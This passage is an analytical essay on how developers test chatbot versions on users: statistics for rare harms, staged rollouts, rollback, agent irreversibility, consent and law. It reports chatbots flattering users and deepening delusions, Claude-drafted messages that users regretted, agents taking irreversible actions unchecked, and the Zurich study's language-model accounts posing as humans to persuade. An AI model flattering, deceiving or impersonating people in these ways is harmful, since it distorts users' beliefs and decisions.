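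Comparing satisfaction between a holdout group and everyone else still means comparing people who may have different standards. To address this, the developer could have both groups try both versions. If both prefer the candid chatbot, the result doesn't depend on which version shaped their preferences. In the invented example, each group would prefer the version it was used to, by 6 to 4 and by 8 to 3. The developer would then know that the policies had influenced the judges, which an ordinary A/B test wouldn't have revealed. The developer could also have some users switch versions for a few weeks to see whether their preference was only a habit.

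Better-informed judgements deal with a different problem, which is that people may not realise what a policy is doing. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Before asking users whether they are glad they consulted a chatbot about an argument, a developer could show them how it would have answered the other person. If it would have taken that person's side just as warmly, users may value its support less. Cheng and colleagues expect that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but didn't test this. How the developer presents this information could also steer users' answers, so someone outside the company should probably write it.

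Some people might still choose the agreeable chatbot after seeing all this, since many in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments valued feeling understood more than getting good advice. Their choice would deserve much more weight than a click, at least where they bear the consequences themselves. The developer could also ask people on their first day how they want the chatbot to treat them when they are wrong. If that answer matches their later, informed choice, the developer has good evidence of what those users want. If it doesn't, the developer can ask what changed their minds, but still has to decide which answer to follow.

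## Harms that a live test cannot detect or undo

A developer who picks the wrong chatbot can ask users what went wrong and release a better one. Learning this way is reasonable when a bad candidate does little harm, the developer notices the harm in time, and fixing the chatbot also repairs the damage. Many changes to a feed or chatbot meet these conditions, but some of the worst harms are noticed too late or remain after the system is fixed.

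### When learning by trial is acceptable

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a general form of the argument in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, retraining changes its behaviour before it does anything irreversible.

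Christiano compares such a system with an ideal one that is fully aligned. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall within the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can matter and $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system learns from its mistakes. Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 100. Ignoring a constant factor, the average shortfall per decision is at most 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. If a single decision could cost 10,000, the limit after a million decisions would be 1,000 per decision, which is no protection at all.

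Mathematicians can prove bounds like this only for models simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. The argument also assumes that the developer scores decisions correctly, so low stakes make a trial safer, but the developer must still choose the right outcome metric. Small harms can also accumulate, and Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through many tiny changes, none of which people understand. For example, a chatbot could make its users slightly more dependent every day without ever making a decision that looks serious.

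### How rare harms escape

Suppose 10,000 people try a new chatbot and none of them has a certain kind of crisis. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). The developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025. Among that many people, a rate just under the limit would mean nearly 240,000 cases.

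Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups too. If only 200 of the 10,000 users were teenagers, the upper limit for teenagers would be 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

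Psychosis and mania also occur among people who never use a chatbot, so the developer has to compare the rates in two arms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of one or the other. Suppose a new version would raise this to 0.08%. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the number of users needed in each arm is

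$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0007 \times 0.9993 + 0.0008 \times 0.9992)}{0.0001^2} \approx 1.2 \text{ million}$$

A test with 37,500 users per arm, enough to detect a one-point gap in solved tasks, would be expected to find 26 cases in one arm and 30 in the other. That difference would probably go unnoticed, but the same difference in rates across 800 million users would mean 80,000 more people every week.

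Even 1.2 million is too low, because the developer won't identify every case correctly. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose its system catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. Nearly two thirds of its flags would then be false alarms, and the test would need about 3.9 million users per arm.

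### Harm behind a good average

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about subjects like relationships. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

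In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs up more often than average. A developer watching only the ratings would count some of this harm as an improvement. Conversations with these problems also seemed to become more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models were responsible, since the people giving feedback may also have changed. An A/B test with the same measurements could have distinguished between the two explanations.

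An average can hide harm even when the metric is a good one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives the example of how long Netflix takes to start a film. Suppose everyone waits 2 seconds under the old version, while under the new one 98% wait 1.9 seconds and 2% wait 6.9. The average is still 2 seconds, but people with slow connections, who were already the most likely to leave, get much worse service.

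Their solution is to compare the whole distribution of waiting times. The new version passes only if, for every waiting time, the share of people who wait longer than that is no higher than under the old version. Anyone who thinks longer waits are worse should then judge the new version at least as good, so the engineers don't have to agree on how much worse. But this test can miss very rare harms. With a million users on each version, the simplest form of the test has a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points for each, far more than the rise from 0.07% to 0.08%.

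Developers can also check whether a new version affects some users differently from others, but this requires a much larger test, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If users fall into two equal groups, the estimated difference between the effects on the two groups has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the true difference is half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the test needs $4^2$, or 16, times as many users. A test that needed 37,500 users per arm would then need 600,000. If the difference is as large as the average effect, four times as many users is enough.

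These figures are for two equal groups that the developer has identified in advance. People at risk of a crisis are a small minority, and the developer may not know who they are. Suppose 1% of users account for all the cases of psychosis and mania, so that the rate among them rises from 7% to 8%. A test on them alone would need only about 11,000 people per arm. But the developer would have to find the users most likely to be harmed and then experiment on them.

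### Screening, staging and stopping

Offline screening avoids this by testing the chatbot without users. OpenAI wrote more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, chosen because they were likely to draw bad responses. Its automated graders rated 92% of the October 2025 model's responses acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. A difference that large would show up in a handful of conversations, whereas the live test needed over a million people. Screening can reliably reject a candidate that fails the test cases. However, the success rate on those cases doesn't apply to ordinary use, and screening only catches harms that someone has thought of and can recognise. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

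A candidate that passes can go to a few users first. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for doing this at Uber.

1. The new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, with a control group of the same size.
2. Software continuously compares the two groups on things like crashes and completed orders.
3. If the new feature does significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and they or the system can switch it off.
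4. If not, the feature goes to 5% of users, then 20%, 50% and finally everyone.

In the simplest version, each stage lasts a day. The system can instead wait until it has enough users to detect a decline of a chosen size, or until its estimate of the risk is low enough. Staging is useful even after a successful A/B test, because a feature that worked in two cities may fail in others.

If the first stage of a rollout reaches 1% of users and the harm appears then, the other 99% never encounter it. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, 1% is still eight million people, which is enough to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That rise would mean about 800 more people with such signs that week, instead of 80,000 if every user had received the change. But this works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins,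 and a five-day rollout would miss a delusion that takes a month to develop.

To decide when to stop a version, developers can monitor it with the same always-valid tests they use to pick winners. These tests limit how often a harmless version sets off an alarm, but they don't guarantee that a harmful one will set one off by any particular date. A cautious developer can accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings, for instance by stopping when the running ratio reaches 5 instead of 20. Up to a fifth of harmless versions might then be stopped by mistake. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping point, at which any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without it, the test of a harmless version could run forever.

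### Keeping performance above a baseline

Bandit algorithms can also limit losses while they learn. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the total reward never to fall too far below what the current version would have earned:

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,m_0$$

Here $m_0$ is the current version's average outcome, $m_s$ is the average outcome for the version that user number $s$ received, and $\alpha$ is the loss the developer will accept. The condition must hold after every user, not only at the end. Suppose the current chatbot solves 60% of tasks and the developer will accept losing a tenth of that, so the floor is 54%. Each user who gets the current version adds 0.06 to a surplus. There is no data yet on the new chatbot, so the algorithm sets its success rate to zero, and trying it on one user subtracts 0.54. Nine users of the current version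 therefore build up enough surplus for one trial. Once the data show that the new chatbot solves at least 50% of tasks, a trial subtracts only 0.04.

With high probability, the total stays above the floor throughout. The simplest version of the method requires the developer to know $m_0$, which *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes as reasonable because a company usually has plenty of data on its current system. The method also assumes that nothing can be worse than a score of zero, which is more doubtful, because a chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking their medication has done far worse than fail at a task.

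The guarantee also covers only the total, so good results for earlier users can offset bad results for later ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proposes a stricter rule, under which the policy can't be much worse than the baseline in any episode. This prevents the algorithm from offsetting a run of bad trials with earlier gains. But the rule applies only to expected performance, so it doesn't protect a particular person from a rare disaster.

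### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback replaces a bad version with an earlier one. It prevents further exposure to harmful behavior if the earlier version was acceptable, which was doubtful when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025. It restores the previous level of performance only if users have not changed in the meantime.

That second assumption fails whenever a policy changes the situation it acts in. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh et al., 2020) points out that exploring can lead a system into states from which it is hard to recover, even if it then switches back to the baseline. Suppose a flattering chatbot has convinced someone that they are the victim of a conspiracy. The older, more candid version may never have caused such a belief, but it now has to respond to a user who holds it and may distrust anyone who disagrees.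 If the person has already left their job or cut off their family, switching models won't reverse that. Of the nearly 50 people whose crises Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, nine were hospitalised.

Withdrawing a version can also hurt people who rely on it. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the nine days around OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for things like work. One person who used it as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and concludes that a technically newer version isn't necessarily an effective replacement for people who have built habits around the old one.

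All these posts used a protest hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such losses are. But they do reveal a problem with long tests. Detecting slow harms takes months, and the longer people use a candidate, the more of them will be upset if the developer withdraws it.

### When it is worth waiting

Testing offline for another month leaves the developer free to launch later, whereas launching now may cause harm that nobody can undo. But users also lose a month of whatever good the new version would have done. Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate is seriously harmful and $d$ the probability that the extra testing would reveal this. Let $L$ be the harm from launching a bad candidate, including any that remains after rollback, and $B$ the benefit lost by delaying a good one. Waiting is worthwhile if

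$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,B$$

Suppose one candidate in ten is harmful and the extra tests would catch half of those. Then waiting is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than 18 times $B$. For a new weight on comments in a feed, a staged trial keeps $L$ small, so waiting would usually be a mistake. For a chatbot that might deepen a delusion, $L$ could easily be hundreds of times $B$. Waiting also has no value if $d$ is zero, as when a developer has run out of ideas for offline tests. The developer must then either run a small, closely watched trial or abandon the candidate.

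Delaying an update can also be more dangerous than releasing it, particularly when the current version is harmful. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health. Holding that update back for a six-month trial would have left distressed people with the worse version. Inference was the better way to choose here, because clinicians could judge the responses directly and had good reason to prefer the new ones. Trial was still useful afterwards for finding effects that the clinicians hadn't foreseen.

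### Agents that act on outside systems

Code completion suits learning by trial because the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it and can easily delete a bad one, although they may miss a hidden fault. Chat is less suitable because a conversation can change what someone believes or does. An agent can send emails, trade cryptocurrency or change a live website, so a single action can do serious damage, possibly while nobody is watching. Restoring an earlier model does not undo what the agent has done.

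Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions taken by its customers' agents, such as running a command or sending a message. By Claude's classification, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that it couldn't undo. Most irreversible actions would be harmless, like sending an email that the user wanted to send, but a developer can't rely on fixing mistakes afterwards when such actions are this routine.

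Human approval can stop a bad action before it happens, but people give it less often when the work is complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted files.

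A developer can make a trial of an agent safer by gradually expanding what the agent may do, as well as how many people can use it. The agent might at first only draft emails, then send them to colleagues, and later write to customers. The developer would learn from the early stages whether its drafts are good, but not how it behaves when nobody checks them, and so would still have to judge whether the agent was ready before letting it send emails unchecked.

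## What users have agreed to and what they are owed

In March 2026 a programmer noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had started writing much shorter plans. The agent can draft a plan and wait for approval before it changes any code, so a detailed plan helps users catch mistakes early. The short plans turned out to be part of an A/B test. The programmer, a paying customer, complained publicly that Anthropic had given no notice and no way to opt out.

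The engineer who ran the test replied in an online discussion of the complaint. The hypothesis was that people given shorter plans would reach their usage limits less often and still get similar results. The strictest of several versions capped plans at 40 lines. The engineer ended the test because early results showed little effect on how often people reached their limits.

One commenter, dkersten, had no objection to A/B testing in general but thought this test was meant to cut Anthropic's costs, and wanted "consistency and reliability" from a professional tool. The engineer's explanation is compatible with that suspicion, since shorter plans could reduce Anthropic's costs as well as customers' usage. The complaint was that Anthropic had tested users without telling them, although nobody was badly hurt and the company was free to change the product.

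### Whether a test needs its own consent

Specific consent means agreeing to a particular experiment after learning what it involves. One argument for it is that it respects autonomy, since people can't decide whether to accept a risk they don't know about. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) describes accepting a company's terms of service as a weak form of consent, because few people read the terms and the terms contain nothing about the particular test.

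Dependence on the tool strengthens this argument. A programmer whose workflow relies on detailed plans can't easily switch to another agent in the middle of a project. A test also makes problems harder to diagnose. A programmer whose plans shrink while colleagues still get long ones may waste hours looking for a mistake in their own settings. If everyone's plans had shrunk on the same day, users would have compared notes and soon worked out why.

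The main argument against requiring specific consent is that companies don't need it to change a product for everyone. Anthropic could have capped every plan at 40 lines on a hunch. If that would have been acceptable, it is hard to see how giving the cap to some users and measuring the result could be worse, since the test imposes the same change on fewer people and the company learns something from it.

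*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson, an education company that critics attacked for randomly showing encouraging messages to students at some schools. Students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems than those who did. If Pearson had expected the criticism, it might have skipped the test and made the worse choice of giving everyone the messages.

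Whether a test adds risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a company that can't run tests launches two new versions a year to everyone, and one of them is bad. A company that can run tests might try fifty versions, half of them bad, on 1% of users each. If the tests catch every bad version, the average user gets 0.25 bad versions a year instead of one. But if each test uses 10% of users, the average rises to 2.5. When tests are easy to run, companies tend to try versions they would never have launched untested, so the argument that testing adds no risk works only if each test involves a small share of users.

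The argument also doesn't justify testing a change without telling users. Companies often announce changes that affect everyone, so if a test should be held to the same standard as a launch, users in the test should get the same notice. Anthropic may not have needed the programmer's permission to shorten the plans, but it could have put a line above each plan explaining why it was short.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

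The best-known dispute about consent began with a Facebook study of whether emotions spread through its News Feed. For one week in January 2012, according to Discover, the company manipulated the feeds of users who didn't know about the experiment. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Polonioli and colleagues report that the first group used 0.1% fewer positive words in their own posts, and the second used 0.07% fewer negative words.

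These effects are tiny, but their publication in June 2014 caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's ordinary terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

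Facebook would probably have avoided the controversy by keeping the results to itself. KevinMD (2014) points out that companies constantly run experiments for internal purposes, such as Google's test of 41 shades of blue to see which got the most clicks on adverts. Facebook attracted criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the answer. A rule that applies only to published experiments gives companies a reason to hide what they learn, including what they learn about harm.

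An op-ed quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) called the outrage misguided and blamed "a kind of moral illusion". Its other example was the dating site OkCupid, which had experimented by telling some couples they were well suited when its algorithm rated them a poor fit. This example doesn't support the op-ed's case very well, because OkCupid couldn't have defended giving false match scores to everyone. It therefore can't defend giving them to a few on the ground that a universal change would have been fine.

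### Do people object to experiments or to bad policies?

Meyer and colleagues tested for the supposed illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of standard safety steps. Each participant read about one of three plans: printing the steps on doctors' badges, putting up posters, or running an experiment comparing the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), badges averaged 3.9, posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. Healthcare workers showed a similar pattern.

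In the written comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, although neither story mentioned consent. Some participants also seemed to assume that experts already know what works, so an expert who runs an experiment looks less competent than one who just makes a decision.

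Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that ratings like these can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out the two at random is unacceptable to 60%. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever option each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated ratings for the less-liked option by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44.

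In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) studied how people judge experiments on changes that companies might make. When people found every version acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one version unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, though less so than that version.

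Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, which removed the need for pairing. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than people's less preferred policy. About 24% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. Though 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

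In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis reproduced the original result but didn't find it consistently in six modified versions of the study, and concluded that experiment aversion doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified studies changed too many things at once to show why the aversion disappeared. Mitkidis says in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that a general aversion would be a problem, because policymakers who expected objections might skip experiments or run them in secret.

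The evidence suggests that a minority of people dislike some experiments regardless of which versions are compared, and that many more object when one of the versions is bad. None of these scenarios involved a chatbot. The product changes in *Critical Condition* are the most similar to an ordinary A/B test, and people judged those experiments by their least acceptable version.

People can accept an experiment and still want to know about it. In *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American social media users, who found four published experiments somewhat acceptable on average. When asked what affects their level of concern about such research, 38.3% called participants' awareness of the study extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the type of data and 11.2% for how long researchers collected it. The questions were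 about academic research, so they don't show whether people expect the same of companies.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members for months. The researchers had posted more than a thousand comments written by language models to test how persuasive they were. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

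The researchers' deception was not acceptable, though their arguments for it were reasonable. They argued that the question was important and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, because people argue differently when they know they may be talking to a machine. But the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members would have objected just as strongly if nobody had been collecting data. The researchers also can't use the defence that a company could impose either version on everyone, because they had no right to show anybody comments from fake victims.

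The university's ethics committee had also reviewed the experiment. It had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

### When the versions have different values

Polonioli and colleagues distinguish tests that tune a system towards the same objective from tests that change the objective. Most tests are of the first kind, and they usually slightly increase or decrease whatever good or harm the system already does. A test that replaces predicted likes with predicted years on the platform could affect some users very differently, so Polonioli and colleagues think companies should take more care to inform people about it.

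Comparing value models often means changing the objective, although it isn't always clear whether a test does that or only tunes the existing one. Meta's three chatbots differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which sounds like tuning, but the one with the heaviest weight kept saying goodbye. It makes more sense to decide how much to tell users by how differently the versions may treat them than by how much of the formula changed.

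Suppose one version tells people plainly when their business plan is bad and the other praises it. A company that has publicly promised an honest assistant can't defend giving the flattering version to everyone. It can't defend giving that version to some users as a test either, because the promise still applies to them. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, already ruled out flattery when OpenAI tested its sycophantic update.

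Warmth is a harder case, because a reserved chatbot and a friendly one can both be acceptable. In medical ethics, the principle of equipoise allows researchers to assign treatments at random when they don't know which is better. Polonioli and colleagues adapt it to A/B tests, and consider a test unfair if there is clear evidence that one version leads to better outcomes. A developer with no idea how warm a chatbot should be seems to meet this standard easily.

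However, users can prefer one policy even when the developer is uncertain which is better. Meyer and colleagues accept that a patient can reasonably refuse to be randomised between two equally effective operations if their side effects differ and the patient minds one set more than the other. Chatbot users can also know what they want before any A/B test. Someone practising for job interviews may want blunt criticism, while someone recently bereaved may not.

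A developer can respect such preferences and still randomise. It could ask users how warm or blunt they want the chatbot to be, then test only versions within the range each person allows. Someone who accepts anything from neutral to friendly could get any version in that range, and someone who asks for blunt answers would stay out of the test. This protects people better than a consent form, but the results would apply only to users who accept more than one version.

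### When users confide in the system

People tell chatbots about illness, grief and abuse. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg) cites evidence that people feel less anxious revealing stigmatised information to a chatbot than to a person. Qualities such as warmth and follow-up questions also lead people to disclose more. Testing a warmer chatbot could therefore change how much private information its users reveal, and the company would hold that information.

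Users in a test receive a version they didn't choose, and the company analyses what they wrote. Someone may not mind a slightly friendlier chatbot but object strongly to a reviewer, or another language model, reading a conversation about their marriage to score it. The company can avoid this by measuring only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits for sensitive conversations, though it is then less likely to notice harm.

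Alzughbi and colleagues showed 157 people descriptions of possible chatbot studies and asked whether they would take part. People were more willing if their data would be anonymised and they were asked for explicit consent, and less willing if the data would be stored for longer or shared more widely. More surprisingly, they were also more willing if their data would be used to train or personalise a model. The studies were hypothetical and people could decline them, so the answers don't show how someone would feel if they discovered that a company had experimented on them while they were describing a bereavement.

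Polonioli and colleagues recommend excluding vulnerable people from tests. If the company then launches the winning version to everyone, the people it excluded get a version that nobody has tested on anyone like them. Rare harms are particularly easy to miss when these people are excluded. Excluding teenagers from a test protects them only if the company also keeps the new version from them until there is other evidence that it is safe, such as experts' ratings of its replies to realistic teenage conversations.

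### Ways to inform users or ask them

| Option | What users get | What it lacks | Effect on the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | A general clause about testing | Few people read it | None |
| Notice in the product | Knowledge that a test is running | No choice, unless the notice comes with one | Small if both arms get the same notice |
| Opt-out | A way to leave | Many people never find the setting | Usually a small bias |
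| Opt-in panel | An informed choice in advance | The views of people who don't volunteer | Often a large bias |
| Debriefing | An explanation afterwards | A chance to refuse beforehand | None during the test |
| Ethics review | Someone checking the risks for them | Any say of their own | None, unless reviewers change the test |

Asking for specific consent to every test would be impractical for a large company. Microsoft runs about 100,000 tests a year, and users who had to approve each one would soon click "agree" without reading. A more realistic policy is to give users a standing notice and an opt-out for minor tests, and to ask for individual consent only for tests that could significantly affect them.

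The usual objection to telling users about a test is that people behave differently when they know about it. That is a good reason not to tell users that they have the "more flattering version", but a weak one in the Claude Code case, because a programmer can see that a plan is short. Anthropic could have labelled the short plans and offered a switch to restore the long ones. Counting how many people used the switch would also have helped Anthropic measure whether they minded.

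Debriefing suits tests that advance notice would spoil, as *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests. It can also limit harm. If a company finds that one version praised nearly every business plan, it should tell the people who used that version, some of whom may be about to spend their savings on a bad plan. A notice that only mentions "improvements to our model" wouldn't help them. Debriefing can't replace consent when the harm happens during the conversation.

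Ethics review gives the decision to people who have time to think about it. In the United States, universities use institutional review boards, panels that can approve a study, reject it or require changes. Microsoft and Meta have set up internal versions, but Polonioli and colleagues question how independent these can be, and note that Facebook's own review had approved the emotion study. Outside boards are slower, and only 6% in one survey had adequate tools for judging internet research. A company could have an outside board agree in advance on a list of routine changes that don't need individual review. Tests of those changes could then go ahead quickly, and the board would have time to properly examine tests of things like candour.

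### How volunteers bias the results

An opt-in panel is the most respectful of these options, but it can lead the developer to choose the wrong version. Suppose 20% of users volunteer for a test of a warmer chatbot. Let $\tau_v$ be its effect on volunteers' satisfaction and $\tau_n$ its effect on everyone else's. If $s$ is the share who volunteer, the effect on all users is

$$\tau = s\,\tau_v + (1-s)\,\tau_n$$

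If 20% of users volunteer, and the warmer chatbot raises satisfaction by 4 points among them but lowers it by 2 among the rest, the average effect across all users is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.8. The test would show +4 because it includes only volunteers. The comparison between its arms is fair, but testing more volunteers would only make the misleading figure more precise.

The error is $(1-s)(\tau_v - \tau_n)$, here 4.8 points. With an opt-out that 5% of users take, the same six-point gap between participants and non-participants would produce an error of 0.3 points. People who make the effort to opt out may be more unusual than people who don't volunteer, so the gap could be wider, but it would have to be 16 times as wide to produce a 4.8-point error.

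Volunteers are likely to differ from other users in ways that affect the results. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who dislike experiments tend not to join them, and that those who join may like researchers more and produce results that fit the hypothesis. People who volunteer to test a chatbot may simply like new models, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's opt-in alpha phase.

The developer can correct for known differences between volunteers and other users by giving more weight to volunteers from underrepresented groups. If a tenth of volunteers are over 60 but a third of all users are, each older volunteer counts more. This works for age or past use, which the developer may have on record, but not for whatever makes one 65-year-old volunteer and another refuse. It is better to use the panel only to look for problems, then run a small randomised test with notice and an opt-out.

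### What the law requires

In the United States, the Common Rule generally requires informed consent and ethics review, with exceptions, for federally conducted or funded research on people. It defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and internal product tests usually fall outside that definition, according to KevinMD. The rule therefore doesn't normally cover a company that pays for its own A/B test and uses the result only to choose a chatbot, because the test is neither federally funded nor research in this sense. The rule can apply if the company works with a university, depending on who collects the data and who pays.

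The Federal Trade Commission has wider reach, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't require consent to A/B tests as such, but a company that advertises a candid chatbot while secretly testing a flattering one might be deceiving its customers. A practice counts as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Secrecy makes a harmful test harder to defend under this standard, since people can't avoid a test they don't know about.

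In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. The orders were for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It hasn't produced any rule on A/B tests, but companies should expect to explain their tests to a regulator.

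The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates what a company does with the data from a test. The company needs a legal basis for using people's data, must tell them the purpose, and shouldn't collect more than it needs. Consent is one basis, but for product improvement companies often rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which requires weighing their interests against the user's. Users can then object, and the company must stop using their data for that purpose unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This is close to a right to opt out of being measured, but it doesn't let users opt out of the version being tested.

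The rules are stricter for data about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions, which people often reveal to chatbots. A company generally needs explicit consent, or one of a short list of other justifications, to use such data. A company that tests how well a chatbot comforts people with depression could therefore need explicit consent to use their data, even if it doesn't need that consent to change the chatbot's tone.

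The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring medical-style consent, but only for certain systems. Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems that aren't yet on the market, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority for approval and register the test. The test can normally run for up to six months and may be extended once, for up to six more. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

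Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before such a test begins. The developer must explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and tell people that they can refuse or leave at any time without being disadvantaged. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would prevent the test and the test does participants no harm. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed only the main requirements for these high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter of the Act, to 2 December 2027.

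A test of two versions of a general chatbot that is already on the market usually falls outside both articles. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm still applies. That ban has been in force since February 2025, and a company couldn't avoid it by giving a manipulative version to only 1% of users.

### What an ordinary chatbot test must satisfy

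These laws generally don't require a company to get specific consent or ethics board approval for a routine test on adults. The company must have a legal basis for using the data, describe its product honestly, and keep manipulative or unreasonably harmful versions out of the test. It may need explicit consent to analyse European users' sensitive conversations.

Users are owed more than this minimum. A reasonable standard would have five conditions.

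1. The company could openly defend giving either version to everyone.
2. It has no good evidence in advance that one version is worse for users.
3. Users can see in the product that tests take place, and can find out afterwards which ones they were in.
4. People who depend on the product for work, or would notice the change, can switch back.
5. Someone outside the team running the test can stop it, and the company tells users about any harm they may still be able to undo.

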